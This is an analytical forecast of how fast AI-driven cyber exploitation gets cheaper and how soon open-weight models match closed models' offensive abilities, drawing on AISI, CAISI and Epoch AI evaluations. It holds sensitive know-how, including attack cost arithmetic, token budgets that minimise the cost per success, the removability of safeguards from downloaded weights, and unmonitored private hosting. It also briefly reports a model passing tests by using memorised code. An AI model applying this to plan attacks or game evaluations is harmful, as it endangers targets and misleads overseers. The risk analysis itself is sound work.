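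In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) corrected for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell fivefold to tenfold a year on most benchmarks.

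SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software, is the closest of their three benchmarks to exploitation. Its cost fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but the estimate rests on 13 data points and has a 90% interval of 0.7-fold to 32-fold, where a factor below one means that costs rose. The twentyfold fall from $1,000 to $50 would take ten months at the top of the interval and would never happen at the bottom.

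The table applies the crossing-time formula to each of these trends, with 90% intervals in brackets where the study gives them.

| What fell | Yearly fall | Time from $1,000 to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token, mid-tier models (Du) | 1.6-fold | 6.7 years |
| Price per token, economy models (Du) | 1.9-fold | 4.8 years |
| Effective price firms paid per token in 2026, if the fall continued (Roytburg) | 2.9-fold | 2.8 years |
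| Cost of a fixed score, software repair (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 1.9 years (10 months to never) |
| Cost of a fixed score, science questions (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 1.8 years (1.2 to 3.3) |
| Cost of a fixed score, mathematics (Gundlach and colleagues) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 1.2 years (0.9 to 1.8) |
| Price per token for a fixed score, science questions (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 0.8 years |

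### Where the fall comes from

A forecaster can be more confident in a rate of decline if its causes are likely to continue. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the fall to better hardware, which by their estimate makes a fixed amount of computing 30% cheaper each year. Another part comes from competition, which has led sellers of closed models to cut their profit margins. To exclude the effect of competition, they looked separately at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can host them. For these models, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell about 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Dividing out the hardware gains leaves a fall of roughly threefold a year from better algorithms.

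In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a faster improvement in algorithms, about sixfold a year. Their figure measures how quickly the computing needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks, not the price an attacker pays to run a model that somebody else has trained.

The two estimates are closer when both are expressed as a yearly fall in the cost of running a model. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the computing needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computing used to train it, so if training needs six times less, running should need about 2.4 times less. Combined with the hardware gains, this gives a 3.5-fold fall in cost each year. The direct estimate of a threefold gain from algorithms, combined with the same hardware gains, gives a 4.3-fold fall.

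For an attacker who uses an open-weight model, the best-supported estimate is that the cost falls four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, the Firefox attack would cost $50 in about two years. A reasonable range is threefold to tenfold a year. None of these rates comes from a study of exploits, and the cost of exploitation could fall at a different rate from the cost of answering science questions.

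The price will also fall less smoothly than the formula implies. Companies rarely change the price of a closed model after release (Gundlach and colleagues found a single case in their data), so the price of an ability stays flat until a cheaper model arrives, then drops at once. Old abilities get cheaper more slowly than new ones. On the science benchmark, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A forecaster who assumes the price of an exploit will keep falling at its first-year rate for five years will probably underestimate how long it takes to become cheap.

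### Fewer tokens for the same result

Newer models often need fewer tokens than older ones to get the same results. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) repeats an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting solved the same share with 5 million, nearly 90% fewer. Anthropic's smart-contract study found that the tokens its models needed for an exploit fell by 70%.

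Using fewer tokens saves less money if the newer model costs more per token. Gundlach and colleagues' rates already include changes in token use because they priced whole benchmarks, so multiplying those rates by a separate estimate of tokens per task would count the saving twice. Du's rates cover only the price per token, so a forecaster can multiply them by such an estimate.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides the most direct evidence on the cost of cyber tasks. It compares pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

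The first pair implies a 2.5-fold fall in four months and the second a 45-fold fall in five. At those rates, the falls over a year would be 15-fold and about 9,000-fold, and the second figure is not credible. V4-Pro's low price is better understood as a single large drop that leaves the cost of those tasks little room to fall further. The comparison also uses advertised prices and includes only tasks easy enough that neither model ever failed. It still shows that the cost of an ability can fall sharply, and faster than the yearly averages, when a capable model with a low price comes out.

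### How long a job an agent can finish

Price trends apply to jobs that some model can already do. To judge when a harder job will become possible, researchers measure time horizons. They collect tasks that take human experts different amounts of time and record how often a model completes each one. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%.

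AISI bases its own estimates on self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if given 2.5 million tokens per task.

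In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the slower pace and almost sixfold at the faster one. Leaving out any single model leaves the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. They failed so rarely that the test could no longer measure how long their horizons were. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

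Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, found a similar pace on other tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes the study, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With 2 million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours.

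Lyptus then reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with 10 million tokens, five times as many as before, and the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. Some of it may come from luck, since the model got a second chance at tasks it had failed and did not have to repeat its successes.

The two studies agree more closely on how fast the horizon grows than on how long it is. In June 2025, an earlier study by Peters, which Lyptus's work extended, found a doubling time of about five months but put the best models' 50% horizon at only six minutes. A rise from six minutes to three hours in eight months would mean a doubling every seven weeks, which neither study found. The gap is more likely due to a change in method, since Peters gave each model one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI to estimate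 human times, and three of the five benchmarks were hacking competitions. Horizons from different studies therefore should not be plotted on the same graph.

A forecaster can turn a horizon into a date by counting doublings. Suppose an exploit would take an expert 40 hours. Starting from Lyptus's 3.1 hours in February 2026, the horizon needs 3.7 doublings to reach that length, which would take 21 months, until November 2027. Starting from 10.5 hours, the horizon with the larger token budget, it would take 11 months, until January 2027. A forecast that doesn't state the token budget can therefore be off by 10 months for that reason alone.

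Autonomous exploitation will probably become useful to attackers before either date. The dates mark when half of all attempts succeed, and an attacker who can try many times unnoticed may accept one success in ten. However, the exercises are tidier than real targets, and AISI warns that its trend does not show how well models would do against defended systems.

### A jump or a faster trend

Sources disagree about how far Mythos Preview departed from the trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and placed the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says recent models' cyber abilities follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump.

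Evidence from general software work fits the Forum's view better. AISI calculated that the horizon on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that pioneered this kind of measurement, doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it. But Epoch AI's index is more relevant to this forecast because it deals mainly with exploits. Even the low end of its interval puts Mythos Preview three months ahead, so the departure looks real for this forecast.

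Forecasts for later dates depend on whether the pace has changed permanently or progress only jumped once. Suppose a job needs four more doublings. At 4.7 months each, they take 19 months, and a one-time jump of seven months reduces that to 12. A permanent change to a doubling time of three months would also give 12 months. The two possibilities give different dates only for harder jobs. With eight doublings to go, the one-time jump gives 31 months and the faster pace gives 24. Two models are too few to show which possibility is right, so a forecast for a distant target should include both.

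### Thirty-two steps through a company network

AISI also runs longer tests in simulated networks. In one, The Last Ones, an agent starts with a foothold in a small company's network of about 20 machines and must complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

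These prices are per attempt, not per completed attack. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the best even when it came out. An attacker who chose V4-Pro for its $1.19 price might never complete the attack.

Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026, and a later version did so in six of ten attempts. If each attempt had cost $85, a success would have cost about $142, though a model with more expensive tokens would have cost more. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average.

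One success in ten attempts is very little evidence about cost. A standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If an attempt with Kimi K3 cost the same $46 as one with GLM-5.2, a success would cost $460 on average at the observed rate, but the true average could be anywhere from about $100 to $18,000. The simulated company also has no defenders or security software, and its designers deliberately left a route through it.

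AISI has since built harder networks. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The success rate did not rise gradually between the two results, so a forecaster extrapolating from the earlier model would have expected more failures.

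### Abilities that have no price yet

The crossing-time formula needs a starting cost, which doesn't exist for a job that no model can do. If *p* is zero, no amount of spending produces a success, however cheap tokens become. The forecast must then estimate both how long it will take until some model can do the job and how long the cost will then take to fall far enough.

Open-weight models recently began to finish exploits for Chrome's V8 component. ExploitBench gives partial credit for intermediate steps towards control of V8. In July 2026, according to CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 did not finish an exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models finished 20 on average. A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which finished exploits in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it. CAISI's and Anthropic's success rates come from different models and possibly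 different settings, so they do not form a trend. Partial scores had been rising before the first complete exploit, so they are worth watching even though partial progress has no direct value to an attacker.

The current release of Chrome may still be in the first part of such a forecast. Ament and colleagues' failed attacks suggest a cost above $33,000 with GLM-5.3. If the true cost were exactly $33,000, falling prices would bring it to $10,000, the limit for a lone professional, in 6 to 13 months. If it were ten times higher, the wait would be 18 months to more than three years. A better open-weight model could make either estimate obsolete on the day of its release by raising the success rate.

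The first model to manage something new may do so at a high price. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model set a high score on a reasoning test in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any fixed score fell. Both can happen at once because if computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

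This matters most for targets such as phones, where the first autonomous exploits could cost far more than an ordinary attacker can afford. But a new release can add abilities without raising the cost. An attempt at The Last Ones cost the same with Opus 4.6 as with Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 got further.

### Buying success with a larger budget

Up to a point, an attacker can pay for a higher success rate by letting an agent work longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular, in which models released in November 2025 performed better with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

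A larger token budget can raise a model's success rate and still make each successful exploit more expensive. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At $1 per million tokens, and if every attempt uses its whole budget, a success costs on average $40 with the small budget and $167 with the large one.

We can calculate the token budget that gives the lowest cost per success. Suppose the success rate *p* is zero at a budget of T0 tokens and rises with the logarithm of the budget *T*, so that *p* = *b* × ln(*T*/T0), where *b* is a constant. The cost per success is then proportional to *T*/ln(*T*/T0), which is smallest when ln(*T*/T0) = 1, or when the budget is about 2.7 times T0. In AISI's illustration, T0 is about 1 million tokens, so the cheapest budget is just under 3 million, and a success costs about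 $37. In AISI and Irregular's results on difficult tasks, the cost per success also fell at first and then rose as agents spent tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong.

Short attempts aren't always enough, however. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. For those tasks, many short attempts could cost a lot and still fail.

Larger token budgets raise the success rate, so a fall in token prices can raise it too. In the illustration, $2 buys 2 million tokens and gives a 5% chance of success. After a tenfold fall in prices, the same $2 would buy 20 million tokens and give a chance of about 23%. A forecaster who projects *p* from tests with a fixed token limit will miss this improvement.

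### Scarce computing and harder targets

Token prices could stop falling if computing becomes scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. The market for AI chips already shows signs of strain. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting chips rose during 2026 while token prices fell.

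Chip rents and token prices can diverge for a while if models become more efficient or sellers accept lower profits. Efficiency can keep improving after sellers have no more margin to cut. An attacker who rents chips to run an altered open-weight model pays the higher rent directly.

On the earlier estimates, better algorithms cut costs threefold a year, and cheaper hardware normally increases that to 4.3-fold. At that rate, the fall from $1,000 to $50 takes 2.1 years. If the price of computing stopped falling, it would take 2.7 years. If that price rose by half every year, costs would only halve annually and the fall would take 4.3 years.

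Defenders can also make exploitation harder. Each flaw that a software maker fixes leaves one fewer for attackers to find, and faster patching would shorten the useful life of an exploit. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May, after some of them got access to Mythos Preview. Part of the increase probably came from higher spending on finding vulnerabilities.

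The data-transfer program curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on it before they tried Mythos Preview, which found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. An attacker with a similar model would have had little to exploit.

A projection can include this by assuming that the tokens needed per success grow by a factor of *h* each year as targets get harder. The cost then falls by a factor of *g*/*h* each year instead of *g*. If token prices fall sixfold a year but the tokens needed double, the cost falls threefold a year, and the $50 Firefox exploit arrives in 2.7 years instead of 1.7. If *h* exceeds *g*, exploits get more expensive even as tokens get cheaper.

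Nobody has measured *h*, and it surely differs between targets. It is close to 1 for an abandoned website plugin but could be large for Firefox in a single week, as the fix of 27 October showed. New code also brings new flaws, so even a well-funded maker cannot count on its software getting harder to exploit every year.

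## Estimating how soon the ability reaches models anyone can run

The forecast needs a date for when attackers can get access to a capable model, separate from the date when using one becomes cheap. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. A larger budget or cheaper tokens would not have improved an ordinary attacker's chance of using it that day.

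A company that runs a closed model on its own machines can watch for misuse, ban accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. An attacker can keep using downloaded weights for years, without the risk of losing an account halfway through a job that comes with renting a closed model. Safeguards on recent open-weight models have rarely stopped attacks in tests, and anyone who holds the weights can remove them.

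Anyone can buy access to some closed models with strong cyber abilities, such as GPT-5.5, which has been publicly available since the spring. An attacker who gets past their safeguards may not have to wait for an open-weight model. The release of an equally capable open-weight model is therefore best treated as the latest date on which the ability becomes available, since some attackers will have had it sooner.

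A forecaster can estimate when the ability will reach models anyone can run by starting from the date a closed model first showed it and adding the open-model delay. This delay is the time an open-weight model takes to match the closed model. Government institutes and independent researchers have measured it for cyber abilities, and most of their estimates fall between four and seven months.

### How the measurements are made

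AISI gives open and closed models the same tests with the same token limits. For each open model, it finds the earlier closed model that did about as well and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of AISI's July range come from different tests. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls there lacks hacking skill or fails to keep track of a long task. The narrow tasks are the better guide for forecasting exploits, since a network attack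 also requires an agent to move between machines and follow a plan for many hours.

DeepSeek V4-Pro shows how much the choice of open-weight model matters. It was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but in The Last Ones it did worse than even Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. An attacker can choose the strongest open-weight model, so a forecaster should track that model rather than the average.

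UK AISI repeated the comparison after Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. Mythos 5 dates from June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was four to five months behind. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, which is a good reason not to assume that it will keep narrowing at its 2025 rate until it closes.

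Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the simplest of the networks had real-time antivirus software on every machine and that its designers had disabled weaker login methods. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, though that price may leave out failed runs.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The relationship can be written as:

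> Odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If its ability exceeds the difficulty by 400 points, the chance is 91%, or odds of ten to one. The method can compare models tested on different sets of tasks, so it can place an open-weight model among older closed ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. Opus 4.6 came out in February and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, a delay of four months, the same as on AISI's narrow tasks. CAISI again estimated a delay of about four months for GLM-5.3, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

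An overall score of this kind can hide large differences between skills. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hacking-competition puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 66%. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. An open-weight model could therefore match a closed one on overall cyber ability and still be months behind at writing exploits. CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 is also less certain than its estimates for the other models because it is based only on ExploitBench scores.

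### Epoch AI's longer delay

Epoch AI's cyber index gives a longer delay. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, which is above the March model GPT-5.4 (157) and below the April models GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165).

Most of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of end date. Mantell and Stewart were writing on 23 October, six to seven months after March or April. But GLM-5.3 was released in the summer, and counting only to the end of August, when its weights were due, gives four to six months.

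*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how much the measured lag can depend on the date chosen. On an index of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model it matched when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The longer count measures how old the best freely available ability is today. A forecaster needs the release-day count, because it measures how long an open-weight model takes to match an ability after a closed model demonstrates it.

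Raschka's estimate of 64 days is also much shorter than any of the cyber estimates. He compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, which leaves out restricted models such as Mythos 5. His index also measures general rather than cyber ability. On Epoch AI's general index, the average delay since January 2026 is four months. Using a general figure to forecast the spread of exploitation would probably give too early a date.

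The table restates the cyber measurements as release-day delays.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Test | Delay when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 70 narrow tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Simulated company network (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Several benchmarks combined (CAISI) | 4 months |
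| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Leading US systems | CAISI's estimate (AsiaOne) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4, March, and GPT-5.5, April | Cyber index (Mantell and Stewart) | 4 to 6 months, recalculated from 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Three better-defended networks (UK AISI) | 4 to 5 months |

### What counts as catching up

An open-weight model can complete a task once long before it can do so reliably. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, and Moonshot AI planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which suggests that open-weight models are less than four months behind Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts. According to CAISI, the best closed models succeeded in six or seven, and the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3.

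The shorter delay applies to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. An attacker with only one chance at a particular company needs a model that succeeds reliably, and will wait longer for it.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's test of GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which an agent had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the scenarios were not identical.

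Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is now at the start of that progression, it is about eight months behind closed models on long attacks, or less if it is further along. Three successes are too few to show which is true, but they are consistent with AISI's finding that open-weight models are further behind on long attacks than on narrow tasks.

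Memorized code can distort these comparisons too. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. A model that has memorized the original can spot what was changed, but a real zero-day usually has no clean original to compare with. Closed models did this as well, so it may not change the estimated delay much. But equal scores on such a test are weak evidence of equal skill against unfamiliar code.

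Developers' own comparisons tend to make the delay look shorter. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on software problems it had written and kept private, and found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

AISI's measurements may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them and a determined attacker might.

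### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, the strongest open-weight models were far behind it. GLM-5.2 arrived on 16 June and could rarely finish an exploit on ExploitBench. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, which put the release at about 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after the Mythos Preview announcement.

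The exact release date makes little difference. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September in which, according to AsiaOne, it called the model the most capable of its kind released to date. Even if the weights had come out that day, the delay would have been 163 days, or 5.4 months.

The evidence conflicts on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic found the two nearly level on ExploitBench, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with such abilities "have now arrived". But on Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind in late October, more than six months after the announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5, a later model in the same series as Mythos Preview, on AISI's networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview at attacking networks, the delay for that skill was at most 211 days, or just under seven months.

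Open-weight models therefore trailed Mythos Preview by about five months in writing exploits and perhaps as much as seven in attacking whole networks. AISI had warned in July that it could not tell from its GLM-5.2 results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but they did so on roughly the usual schedule.

### When the closed model stays private

Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview before announcing it on 7 April, since it had to train and test the model first. Raschka notes that laboratories in general may reach a score with a private model well before the public sees one. If Anthropic had a working version six weeks before the announcement (an invented figure), the delay measured from when the ability first existed would be about six months instead of 4.7.

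An unreleased ability might also take longer to copy. Without access to a model, rival developers can't train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. They may not know the ability is possible, and they have less commercial reason to hurry if no customer can buy the original.

So far there is little evidence that restricting access to a model delays open-weight models from matching it. Opus 4.6 was on general sale, and an open-weight model matched it in four months. Mythos Preview was restricted, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched its exploit-writing in 4.7 months. If the restriction delayed the spread of that skill at all, it did so by about three weeks. But Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, and the delay might be different for a model that a laboratory kept entirely secret.

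Secrecy would also make the forecast's method unreliable. Suppose a laboratory builds a phone-hacking model in January and tells nobody, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears in August. The true delay is seven months, but a forecaster who relies on announcements would see no delay and get no warning, because the open-weight model would be the first one they heard about.

Measured delays are also biased towards the short side, because the table leaves out abilities that open-weight models have not yet matched. A forecaster should therefore allow for delays of up to ten months, the longest that AISI measured in 2025, and treat about five months as the most likely delay for writing exploits.

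Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. An open-weight model would reach that score in late March 2027 if the delay is five months from 23 October 2026, and in late August if it is ten months. The true dates could be a little earlier because both closed models came out before Epoch AI published the scores.

### Restricting access to the strongest models

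Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploitation.

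A programme of this kind governs only one company's model, so another company can still build the same ability or offer it on easier terms. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by June, OpenAI had made its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued on 26 June that open-weight models had already made the question of who should have Mythos irrelevant. This was premature, because CAISI judged the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed models. Two months later, GLM-5.3 made the argument much stronger, at least for exploits.

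Z.ai objects to restricted access on principle. According to Baptista and Chen, it argues that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Maintainers of small projects are indeed unlikely to be among the first to get access through a programme like Glasswing. Z.ai's argument doesn't affect the length of the delay, but it helps explain why some developers will keep publishing weights. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses the separate dispute over whether such releases have already caused serious harm.

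Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks, during which only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments, according to Axios. That is about a tenth of the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The hold was also incomplete, because Z.ai published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash before those of the main model. Flash later combined two known Chrome flaws for $20.40.

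Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot AI tried to weaken the model by removing hacking data before it published the weights. Yet the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, perhaps because general skill at programming and planning makes up for much of what Moonshot removed. However, AISI rented the model online, so the downloadable version could be weaker if the two differ. The networks also did not test exploit-writing on its own. A forecaster might allow for a slightly longer delay when a developer takes such steps, but should not assume that they will keep the ability out.

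### Copying a model or training it through practice

Distillation lets a developer skip some of the leader's work by training a student model on the leader's answers, which can be much cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error. Limits on access to the leader's model can therefore slow down a rival who depends on copying.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design. The company rewarded the model for completing tasks in many simulated workspaces, including finding security flaws. By Z.ai's own measurements, the model's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company aimed to improve the model's ability to find flaws and did not intend so large a gain in exploiting them.

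This training requires problems whose answers software can check, and anyone can collect many old vulnerabilities to use as problems. Withholding Mythos Preview from Z.ai could not prevent Z.ai from using them.

Only 59 days passed between the release of GLM-5.2's weights and the announcement of GLM-5.3. Once an open-weight model is generally capable enough, it can apparently go from rarely succeeding at writing exploits to nearly matching Mythos Preview at it in about two months.

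### The cost of running a downloaded model

Anyone may download GLM-5.3, but almost nobody can run it on a home computer. It has 753 billion parameters, so its weights would fill 753 gigabytes in the compressed form CAISI used for GLM-5.2, which takes one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need six of them. In practice an attacker would rent a server with eight.

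Anthropic's estimate for altering the model implies that renting a chip costs about $2 an hour. At that price, a 48-hour attempt like those on Firefox costs $768 on eight chips. A hobbyist with $1,000 could afford one attempt, although one server can run several agents at once. A lone professional could afford about a dozen attempts.

Renting the model from Z.ai can be much cheaper. The company charges $0.26 per million tokens for text that the model has already processed. If a 48-hour attempt uses 800 million tokens and nearly all of them qualify for that price, the attempt costs a little over $200.

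A private server costs more but gives attackers secrecy and protection from being cut off. Attackers who don't expect a provider to notice them can do without one, so hosting costs add little to the delay. The most careful hobbyists, however, will have to wait for smaller models or cheaper chips. GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, already needs less than half as much memory.

### Efficiency, chips and the leaders' advantage

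Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why a delay persists even though AI keeps getting cheaper. When training becomes more efficient, a developer with a modest budget can reach an ability that once required a large one. But the biggest spenders benefit from the same improvement and use it to reach new abilities first.

A simple model turns this argument into months. Suppose the leader spends *r* times as much computing on training as its follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present ability when efficiency has improved by a factor of *r*, so:

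> Delay in years = ln(r)/ln(g)

With the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold advantage in computing gives a delay of 15 months. The observed delay of about five months would correspond to only a 2.1-fold advantage. Either the leaders' advantage in this area is small, or followers also gain from copying, published ideas and cheap further training of the kind Z.ai used. The model omits the last three factors, so it is better at showing how a change would affect the delay than at predicting the delay.

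As a rough estimate, if export controls doubled the leaders' advantage in computing, the delay would grow by ln(2)/ln(6) years, or a little under five months. That would roughly double the present delay.

Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. GLM-5.3 came out two months later. It doesn't refute Hamal, because it is still several months behind the best American models, but a lag that short gives little protection to anyone with an unpatched computer. Chip limits also have less effect on developers when they improve an existing model than when they train a new one from scratch. The National Academies' panel expected controlled access, export controls and limits on distribution to slow the spread of offensive abilities, but thought these measures were unlikely to last.

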